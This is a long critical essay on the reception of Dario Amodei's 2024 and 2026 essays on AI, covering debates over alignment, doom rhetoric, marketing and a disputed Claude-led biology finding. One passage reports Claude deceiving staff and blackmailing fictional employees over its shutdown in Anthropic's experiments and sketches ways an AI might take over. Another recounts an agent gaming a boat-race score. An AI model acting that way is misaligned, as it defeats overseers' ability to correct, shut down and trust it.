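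Belfield's objection exposes a conflict with the preface, where Amodei wanted an outcome that leaves everyone better off. The entente would isolate "our worst adversaries" until they were better off giving up the contest. Their citizens might gain, but their rulers, who would decide whether to cooperate, would lose power. Amodei concedes that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with". This partly answers his own complaint about unstated assumptions, since he has at least stated his. He then weakens the concession by remarking that attempts to imagine a good world seem to end up in roughly the same place.

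### Assuming the can opener

Mowshowitz liked the essay "a lot" and found its details thoughtful, but he said that Amodei had assumed a solution to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims people intend. He compared this to the old joke about a stranded economist who has only tinned food and assumes a can opener. The Verge counted one mention of the word "alignment" in the essay. Oliver Habryka, quoted in the newsletter, compared the essay to a description of the wonderful things people could do if they could shape nuclear explosions at will. He said that building the bomb is the easy part and that nobody knows how to control the blast.

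Amodei's defenders replied that he had said he was describing a world in which everything goes right, and that an author can explore such a world without claiming it will happen. Andrew Critch, who is himself quite worried about AI risk, told critics on Habryka's side that the essay was a necessary answer to the question "What future are we fighting for?" He thought the people building AI were its most important audience, and conceded that it was not the best reading for someone drafting laws.

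North thought the condition made the essay empty, because it is a tautology that the world will be better "if everything goes right". But Amodei's claims are not tautologies, because he also says how much better and how soon, for example that a century of progress in biology could fit into a decade. He could be wrong about both even if alignment turned out to be easy.

The assumption that alignment is solved is a bigger problem in the section on politics. Mowshowitz argued that how people solve alignment will largely determine who controls powerful AI, so Amodei cannot assume a solution and then ask whether democrats or autocrats will prevail. The entente strategy is also a problem because it tells democracies to scale up quickly before powerful AI arrives, when nobody can yet assume that alignment is solved. The physicist Max Tegmark called racing ahead in those circumstances suicide. Even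 if that word is too strong, a plan for reaching the future Amodei describes has to address risks that a forecast can set aside.

### What he may have held back

Some readers suspected that Amodei expected a stranger future than he described, since he had defended the essay's tameness in a footnote as good for society. Matthew Barnett objected that what matters is whether the tame version is accurate, not whether society is ready for a stranger one. He did not accuse Amodei of dishonesty, but he noted that the footnote is attached to a sentence about "my predictions". Ajeya Cotra read the essay as a lower bound on what AI could do once the biggest dangers were out of the way. Another reader took it as a description of what would be good, not a forecast. Mowshowitz concluded that Amodei had not made clear whether he was predicting the pace he described or hoping that things would go no faster.

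The difference matters for the leverage argument. If market forces drive AI forward regardless, it is unclear what would keep it to a speed people can absorb. Governments might, or a country with a long lead might choose to slow down, but Amodei mentions neither. If he was counting on one of them, the moderate pace of his good future is another benefit that depends on effort.

Readers who fear that AI could kill everyone had a harsher complaint. They said Anthropic had published nothing about extinction that an ordinary person would find as clear and complete as this account of the benefits. The company preferred to write about "catastrophic" risks, a term that also covers far smaller disasters. These readers thought that Anthropic, which sells AI, was giving the public a filtered version of Amodei's beliefs that presented his hopes more clearly than his worst fears.

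Amodei had already stated those fears publicly. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI and raised existential risk in written testimony to the US Senate. But Senate testimony does not reach the same readers as a popular essay. Defenders answered that an essay about success can assume that alignment works, and that a text for the general public cannot include every qualification. Both are fair defenses of this essay, but they do not explain why Anthropic had not already written the companion piece on risks, which by the leverage argument should have come first. Amodei published a long essay on the risks in January 2026, fifteen months after "Machines of Loving Grace."

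### What supporters and specialists made of it

Losey, a lawyer who writes about AI, admired the essay for its detail and its author. He thought Altman had made similar predictions for years without the scientific knowledge or ethical reputation to back them, whereas Amodei had a doctorate in biophysics and a record of talking about AI's dangers. He rejected the view that the essay was only a sales pitch, though he granted that money, fame and power also motivate people in the industry. Amodei's years of caution evidently made his optimism more credible to Losey, as one would expect from the argument about propaganda. However, Amodei's training is a much better reason to trust him on proteins and neurons than on central banks.

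Economists were cautious but not dismissive. Tyler Cowen, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought human imperfections and existing institutions and laws would slow progress more than Amodei expected. But he agreed with much of the essay, and Amodei had been right to doubt that he held the extreme view. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, noted that people often still disagree on such questions after exchanging information, because each falls back on what feels reasonable. He said a country of geniuses in a datacenter would be so odd that it is hard to know whose intuitions to trust. If he is right, a concrete vision may clarify disagreements without doing much to settle them. Amodei thanks the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson for reviewing drafts, though this doesn't mean they endorsed the essay.

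The angriest specialist was an anonymous commenter in the discussion daHIFI started, who claimed about fifteen years' work in international development. The commenter objected to Amodei calling himself "an informed amateur" in the field, on the grounds that amateurs with power have done a lot of harm there. Amodei had written that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa by market forces, without philanthropy. The commenter replied that philanthropists help extend coverage to places where demand is too low to cover the cost of towers and electricity. If so, the example counts against Amodei, because the poorest people are likely to go without in those places. Another commenter asked who would pay for all the laboratories, and why the country of geniuses would not end up running pornographic chatbots and swindling pensioners. The wording is crude, but Amodei relies on markets to deliver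 most of the benefits, and pornography and fraud are profitable too.

Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, largely supported the essay. He agreed that the benefits would come without anyone hyping them, and he found the essay more exciting than Altman's writing because it came from someone known for talking about risks. Assuming people would solve alignment and build powerful AI, he accepted most of the essay's predictions, even those about democracy. But he worried that even then, if artificial geniuses made all the progress, humanity would go from active participant to spectator, or in his phrase, from travellers of the cosmos to "mere cosmic luggage".

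In The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero asks what becomes of a species that no longer makes its own discoveries, and suggests that Amodei may never have considered this. That is not quite fair. Amodei argues that a task does not become meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and he happily spends a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain. He thinks meaning comes mostly from other people. That is a sensible answer for someone deciding how to spend their time, but it doesn't help much with Romero's question about the species.

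## Has the argument held up since 2024?

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on how powerful AI could go wrong and what companies and governments should do about it. It shows how he applies his rules when he is frightening readers instead of encouraging them. He found the essay daunting to write, whereas *Machines of Loving Grace* had felt like giving form to "surpassingly beautiful music" that had been in his head for years.

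### Prophecies of doom

Once again he starts with advice on how to discuss the subject, asking people to "avoid doomerism". By this he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". In his view, some of the least sensible people became the loudest in 2023 and 2024, using the language of religion and science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash certain, and that by 2025 many politicians cared about AI's opportunities and not its risks. He also asks people to admit uncertainty and to "intervene as surgically as possible", starting with light regulation and adding more only if the evidence of danger grows.

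In a footnote, Amodei calls the warning against doomerism "symmetric" to what he wrote in 2024, because prophecies of salvation and doom are unhelpful "for basically the same reasons". But he carries over only two of the four reasons from 2024, his objections to grandiosity and to science fiction. He leaves out the worry about propaganda, although a company can profit from a warning too. He also leaves out the leverage argument, which doesn't need a counterpart because it was a reason to talk about risks in the first place.

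Amodei now gives a better reason for avoiding religious talk about technology. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he said only that such talk was dangerous. He now says that it puts people off and the issue becomes a matter of political identity, and then nobody can pass a law.

Amodei follows his rule against grandiosity about as well in his later essay as he did in "Machines of Loving Grace". He opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He names the chapter on rebellious AI after a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At the end he imagines the same trial on "thousands of worlds" and says that the outcome here will depend on "our spirit and our soul". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) called the essay "an impassioned prophecy".

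### How plainly he put the danger

Some readers of the 2024 essay complained that Anthropic described its hopes more clearly than its worst fears. Amodei answers much of that complaint in the new essay. He writes that a country of AI geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he suggests several ways it might come to make that choice. For example, it might take a moral argument to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or it might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He also reports that in Anthropic's own experiments, Claude deceived the company's employees when its training data suggested that Anthropic was evil, and sometimes blackmailed fictional staff who controlled its shutdown switch when told it would be shut down.

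Amodei argues that someone with the skill to release a plague usually has a career and a lot to lose, while the loner who would like to do it usually lacks the skill. A chatbot that could guide anyone through making a biological weapon would remove that protection.

The essay is vaguer about how likely any of this is. Amodei calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" but gives no figure. He says theory alone can't show that misalignment is inevitable or even probable, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

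Mowshowitz liked much of the essay but thought it too soft. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that Amodei writes "autonomy" when he means that AI might take over or that everyone might die. The complaint is only partly fair, since the word "exterminate" appears several times under that mild heading. But a busy official may read only the headings, and Mowshowitz argued that people who would rather not listen will use any excuse not to.

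He was angrier about the attack on doomerism, which he read as a way of dismissing anyone who speaks more plainly than Amodei does. The claim that a superhuman AI could kill everyone is about physical consequences, and sounding like a sermon or a novel doesn't make it less likely to be true. He thought it "pretty rich" to hear this complaint from the head of a company named Anthropic who had just quoted *Contact*. He also rejected Amodei's account of the backlash, which he attributed mainly to a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and he said these people constantly talk in quasi-religious terms.

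Amodei doesn't name the people he criticises, which makes it hard to judge whether he describes them correctly. He says pessimists tend to assume an AI with one narrow, overriding goal. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who says the number of goals is irrelevant. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence pursuing paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would be as dangerous as one pursuing only paperclips, and that theorists use the single goal because it is easier to explain. Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who said that leaving critics unnamed let Amodei portray them as "crazy weirdos" while still being able to deny that he meant anyone in particular.

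Amodei discusses the pessimists' argument about power-seeking at some length, so he does more than call them names. But Mowshowitz is right about the definition of "doomerism." The term covers both a belief, which evidence could count against, and a manner of speaking. In 2024 Amodei kept the two separate, saying that he disliked the science-fiction style but was not calling the technologies impossible. His 2026 definition applies the same label to people who calmly conclude that doom is inevitable and people who shout about it.

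### When the warning is the sales pitch

Amodei's second reason for saying little about AI's benefits assumed that praise from an AI company sounds like propaganda. This favours talking about risks instead of benefits only if warnings sound less like propaganda than praise does. By 2026, many people thought that warnings sounded like propaganda too.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, wrote that the risk essay was as much "a novella-length marketing message" as a call to action. Anthropic has found that its focus on safety helps it win corporate customers, because the work that makes a model less dangerous also makes it more reliable and easier to control. Kahn found it telling how often Amodei mentions Claude's "constitution", the document of values that Anthropic uses in training and that distinguishes Claude from its rivals. He did not think Amodei was insincere, but he pointed out that Anthropic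 sells what Amodei thinks humanity needs.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a less friendly version of the charge in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means frightening the government into passing rules that a rich company can afford to follow but its smaller competitors cannot. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

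He was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had published a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who turn the light on AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark called himself both an optimist and "deeply afraid", though by optimism he mostly meant confidence that the technology would keep getting more powerful. He also described an AI that he and Amodei had studied in 2016, which was supposed to win a boat race. Instead, it went in circles and repeatedly set itself on fire, because that scored more points.

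Clark's speech, with its creatures and fairy tales, has much of the tone that Amodei would advise against three months later, but its proposals were milder. Clark wanted companies to publish more data about their systems, and he thought people in AI should spend less time pressing their own theories of disaster on the public and more time asking what the public was worried about. He called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

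The charge of regulatory capture is weaker than the charge of marketing. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. The two state laws he cites, in California and New York, are aimed at the developers of the most advanced models, so they are unlikely to ruin the start-ups they exempt. The rules could still help Anthropic against its large rivals if it already does most of what they require and the others do not.

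Amodei himself weakens the argument that Anthropic proved its sincerity by annoying the government. He writes that many people told him to stop criticising official policy because it could lead to unfavourable treatment, then adds that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year the company had been doing so. That may well reassure other executives who are thinking of speaking up, but it also gives a cynic grounds to say that candour has been good for business.

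The criticism continued as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In June 2026, Amodei answered critics of "doom marketing", including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who called the idea that AI could wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics*, 2026). In October, Senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026).

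A listed company has reason to sound less alarming, and there are some signs that Amodei has softened his message. He had predicted that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but by August 2026 he was describing AI as multiplying output instead of destroying jobs. Ma (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Altman had changed his message in the same way while both companies were moving towards stock market listings. Amodei may have changed his mind, but this is also the kind of drift he feared from "talking your book", and outsiders cannot tell whether conviction or commercial interest explains the change.

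The drift did not go very far. In late November, a week after Anthropic went public and on a day when its shares fell below their offer price, Amodei said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Others had made much the same complaint about his warnings.

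### "Actually curing cancer"

The fullest argument about Amodei's tone came in August 2026. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said on the *All-In* podcast that Amodei's warnings had helped turn the public against AI and fed opposition to data centres. He wrote on X that Amodei, as the head of a company about to become one of the world's most important, should try "to be a more positive advocate for his own industry" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*, 2026).

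Baker also said that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. This is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and the sources are anonymous. If Amodei did say this, he was being grandiose in the sense he had warned against. Anthropic's head of communications called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, noted Sacks's reply that Amodei had not directly addressed the claim himself. Amodei did say that AI tends to concentrate economic power, and that this is very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist.

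Amodei replied to Baker in a long post. He said his messages had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits" and that social media clips made him sound gloomier than he was. The claim of balance is a fair description of his two big essays, but it is an odd defence for him to choose, because the leverage argument implies that he should *not* be balanced.

He also denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause of the public's dislike of AI. He blamed "a crisis of trust" that went back decades, in which ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". This may be right, but it is awkward for him because he wrote the January essay to "jolt people awake", and the leverage argument holds that warnings are worth making because they change what people do. Warnings that can do that can presumably also alarm the public. He could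 answer that his warnings are aimed at lawmakers and researchers, or that they make people careful without making them hostile, but a flat denial is not an adequate answer to Baker's charge.

Amodei then rejected the idea that better advertising would help. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that saying AI will cure cancer is "more a cliche than it is inspiring", that most people think it deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. According to Ma, he said there were "early glimmers" of impressive results but vowed to make no empty promises in the meantime. He said he would be honest about the risks, which he thought was "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them for earning trust.

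Amodei was retreating from both halves of the 2024 preface. He had argued there that people need an inspiring vision, and had offered one that included nearly eliminating cancer. Two years later he thought such a promise no longer inspired anyone, at least as a slogan. He might say that a detailed essay still can, but he did not say so to Baker. He had also implied in 2024 that talking about risks would make a company look less like a propagandist, but he now claimed only that it would probably do no harm.

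Amodei has also changed his view on leaving AI's benefits to market forces. In a later essay on policy, he lists scientific innovation among five areas of government that need rethinking because of AI. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier reliance on the market, although it fits his old complaint about slow clinical trials.

Anthropic's revenue growth gives little support to Baker's fear that gloom is bad for business. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reported that the company's revenue had grown 14-fold in the second quarter. Gloom may do more harm to companies that need to build data centres near sceptical voters.

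### A discovery to announce

Less than six weeks after that vow, on 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had opened a molecular biology laboratory earlier in the year, and that a system of 950 Claude agents had made the laboratory's first discovery after 21 hours of work. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the agents had noticed an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses, consisting of repeats around an enzyme that biologists already knew about. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before, and called the find "reminiscent" of the one that led to CRISPR.

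Biologists objected at once, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. One wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The discovery comes when someone works out what the cluster does, and by early October nobody had. Amodei's own example of delay supports their objection, because biologists took some 25 years to see what CRISPR could do. So even if Claude has found something as important as CRISPR, that may not be clear for a long time.

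The other objection came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, who said his team had already found this pattern and had been sharing its unpublished work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Hunt reported that Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people at Anthropic had steered the search more than the company suggested, but he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude. Anthropic denied it, as *Media Monitor* noted, but Mestre said he would stop using Claude.

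The announcement followed Amodei's advice on style. It described a specific enzyme and a specific number of hours, without science-fiction imagery, and it reported a result instead of promising one, which he had told Baker would work. It still raised the suspicion he wanted to avoid, because Anthropic claimed a discovery before anyone knew what it had discovered, and because it gave the credit to its product. MIT Technology Review observed that AI companies could present their systems as tools, like microscopes, but prefer to say that the systems make the discoveries. Anthropic would have faced much less argument if it had presented its system as a tool.

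Being concrete did help in one respect. Biologists could challenge the claim within days because Anthropic had said what the agents found.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to be seen doing biology. R&D World, covering an event the company held for scientists in June, judged that Anthropic was not really becoming a drug developer but was "positioning itself to look like one" to the customers it hoped to win. The company also still makes some promises. Its share offering web page mentions the hope of cures for major diseases, which is close to the cliché that Amodei says people find deceptive.

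### What the public seems to think

Amodei's claims about audiences are still based on his own impressions, and he gives no figure for the "most people" who think talk of curing cancer is deceptive.

Americans have turned against part of the industry. In a Gallup survey from May 2026, reported by Platformer, 71 per cent somewhat or strongly opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear power plant. Local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 American data centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. But people can object to a nearby data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills without having any view on what Amodei says, so the survey doesn't show whether he or Baker is right about the cause.

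In September, an Anthropic employee four months into the job publicly warned that AI could end humanity. The posts drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which described AI companies as panicking about public opinion and unsure how to show the benefits amid so many horror stories. The response counts against the idea that only sober language gets attention, and it supports Mowshowitz, who had written that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying". But Amodei worried that people would notice grandiose talk and then not take it seriously, which view counts don't measure.

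An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could show randomly assigned groups the same hopeful forecast about cancer, attributed to an AI company for some and to a hospital for others, and ask how much they believed it. They could then compare a plain version with one written like science fiction, and repeat both tests with a warning. If people discounted the company's warning as heavily as its hopeful forecast, Amodei's worry about propaganda would give him no reason to prefer one to the other.
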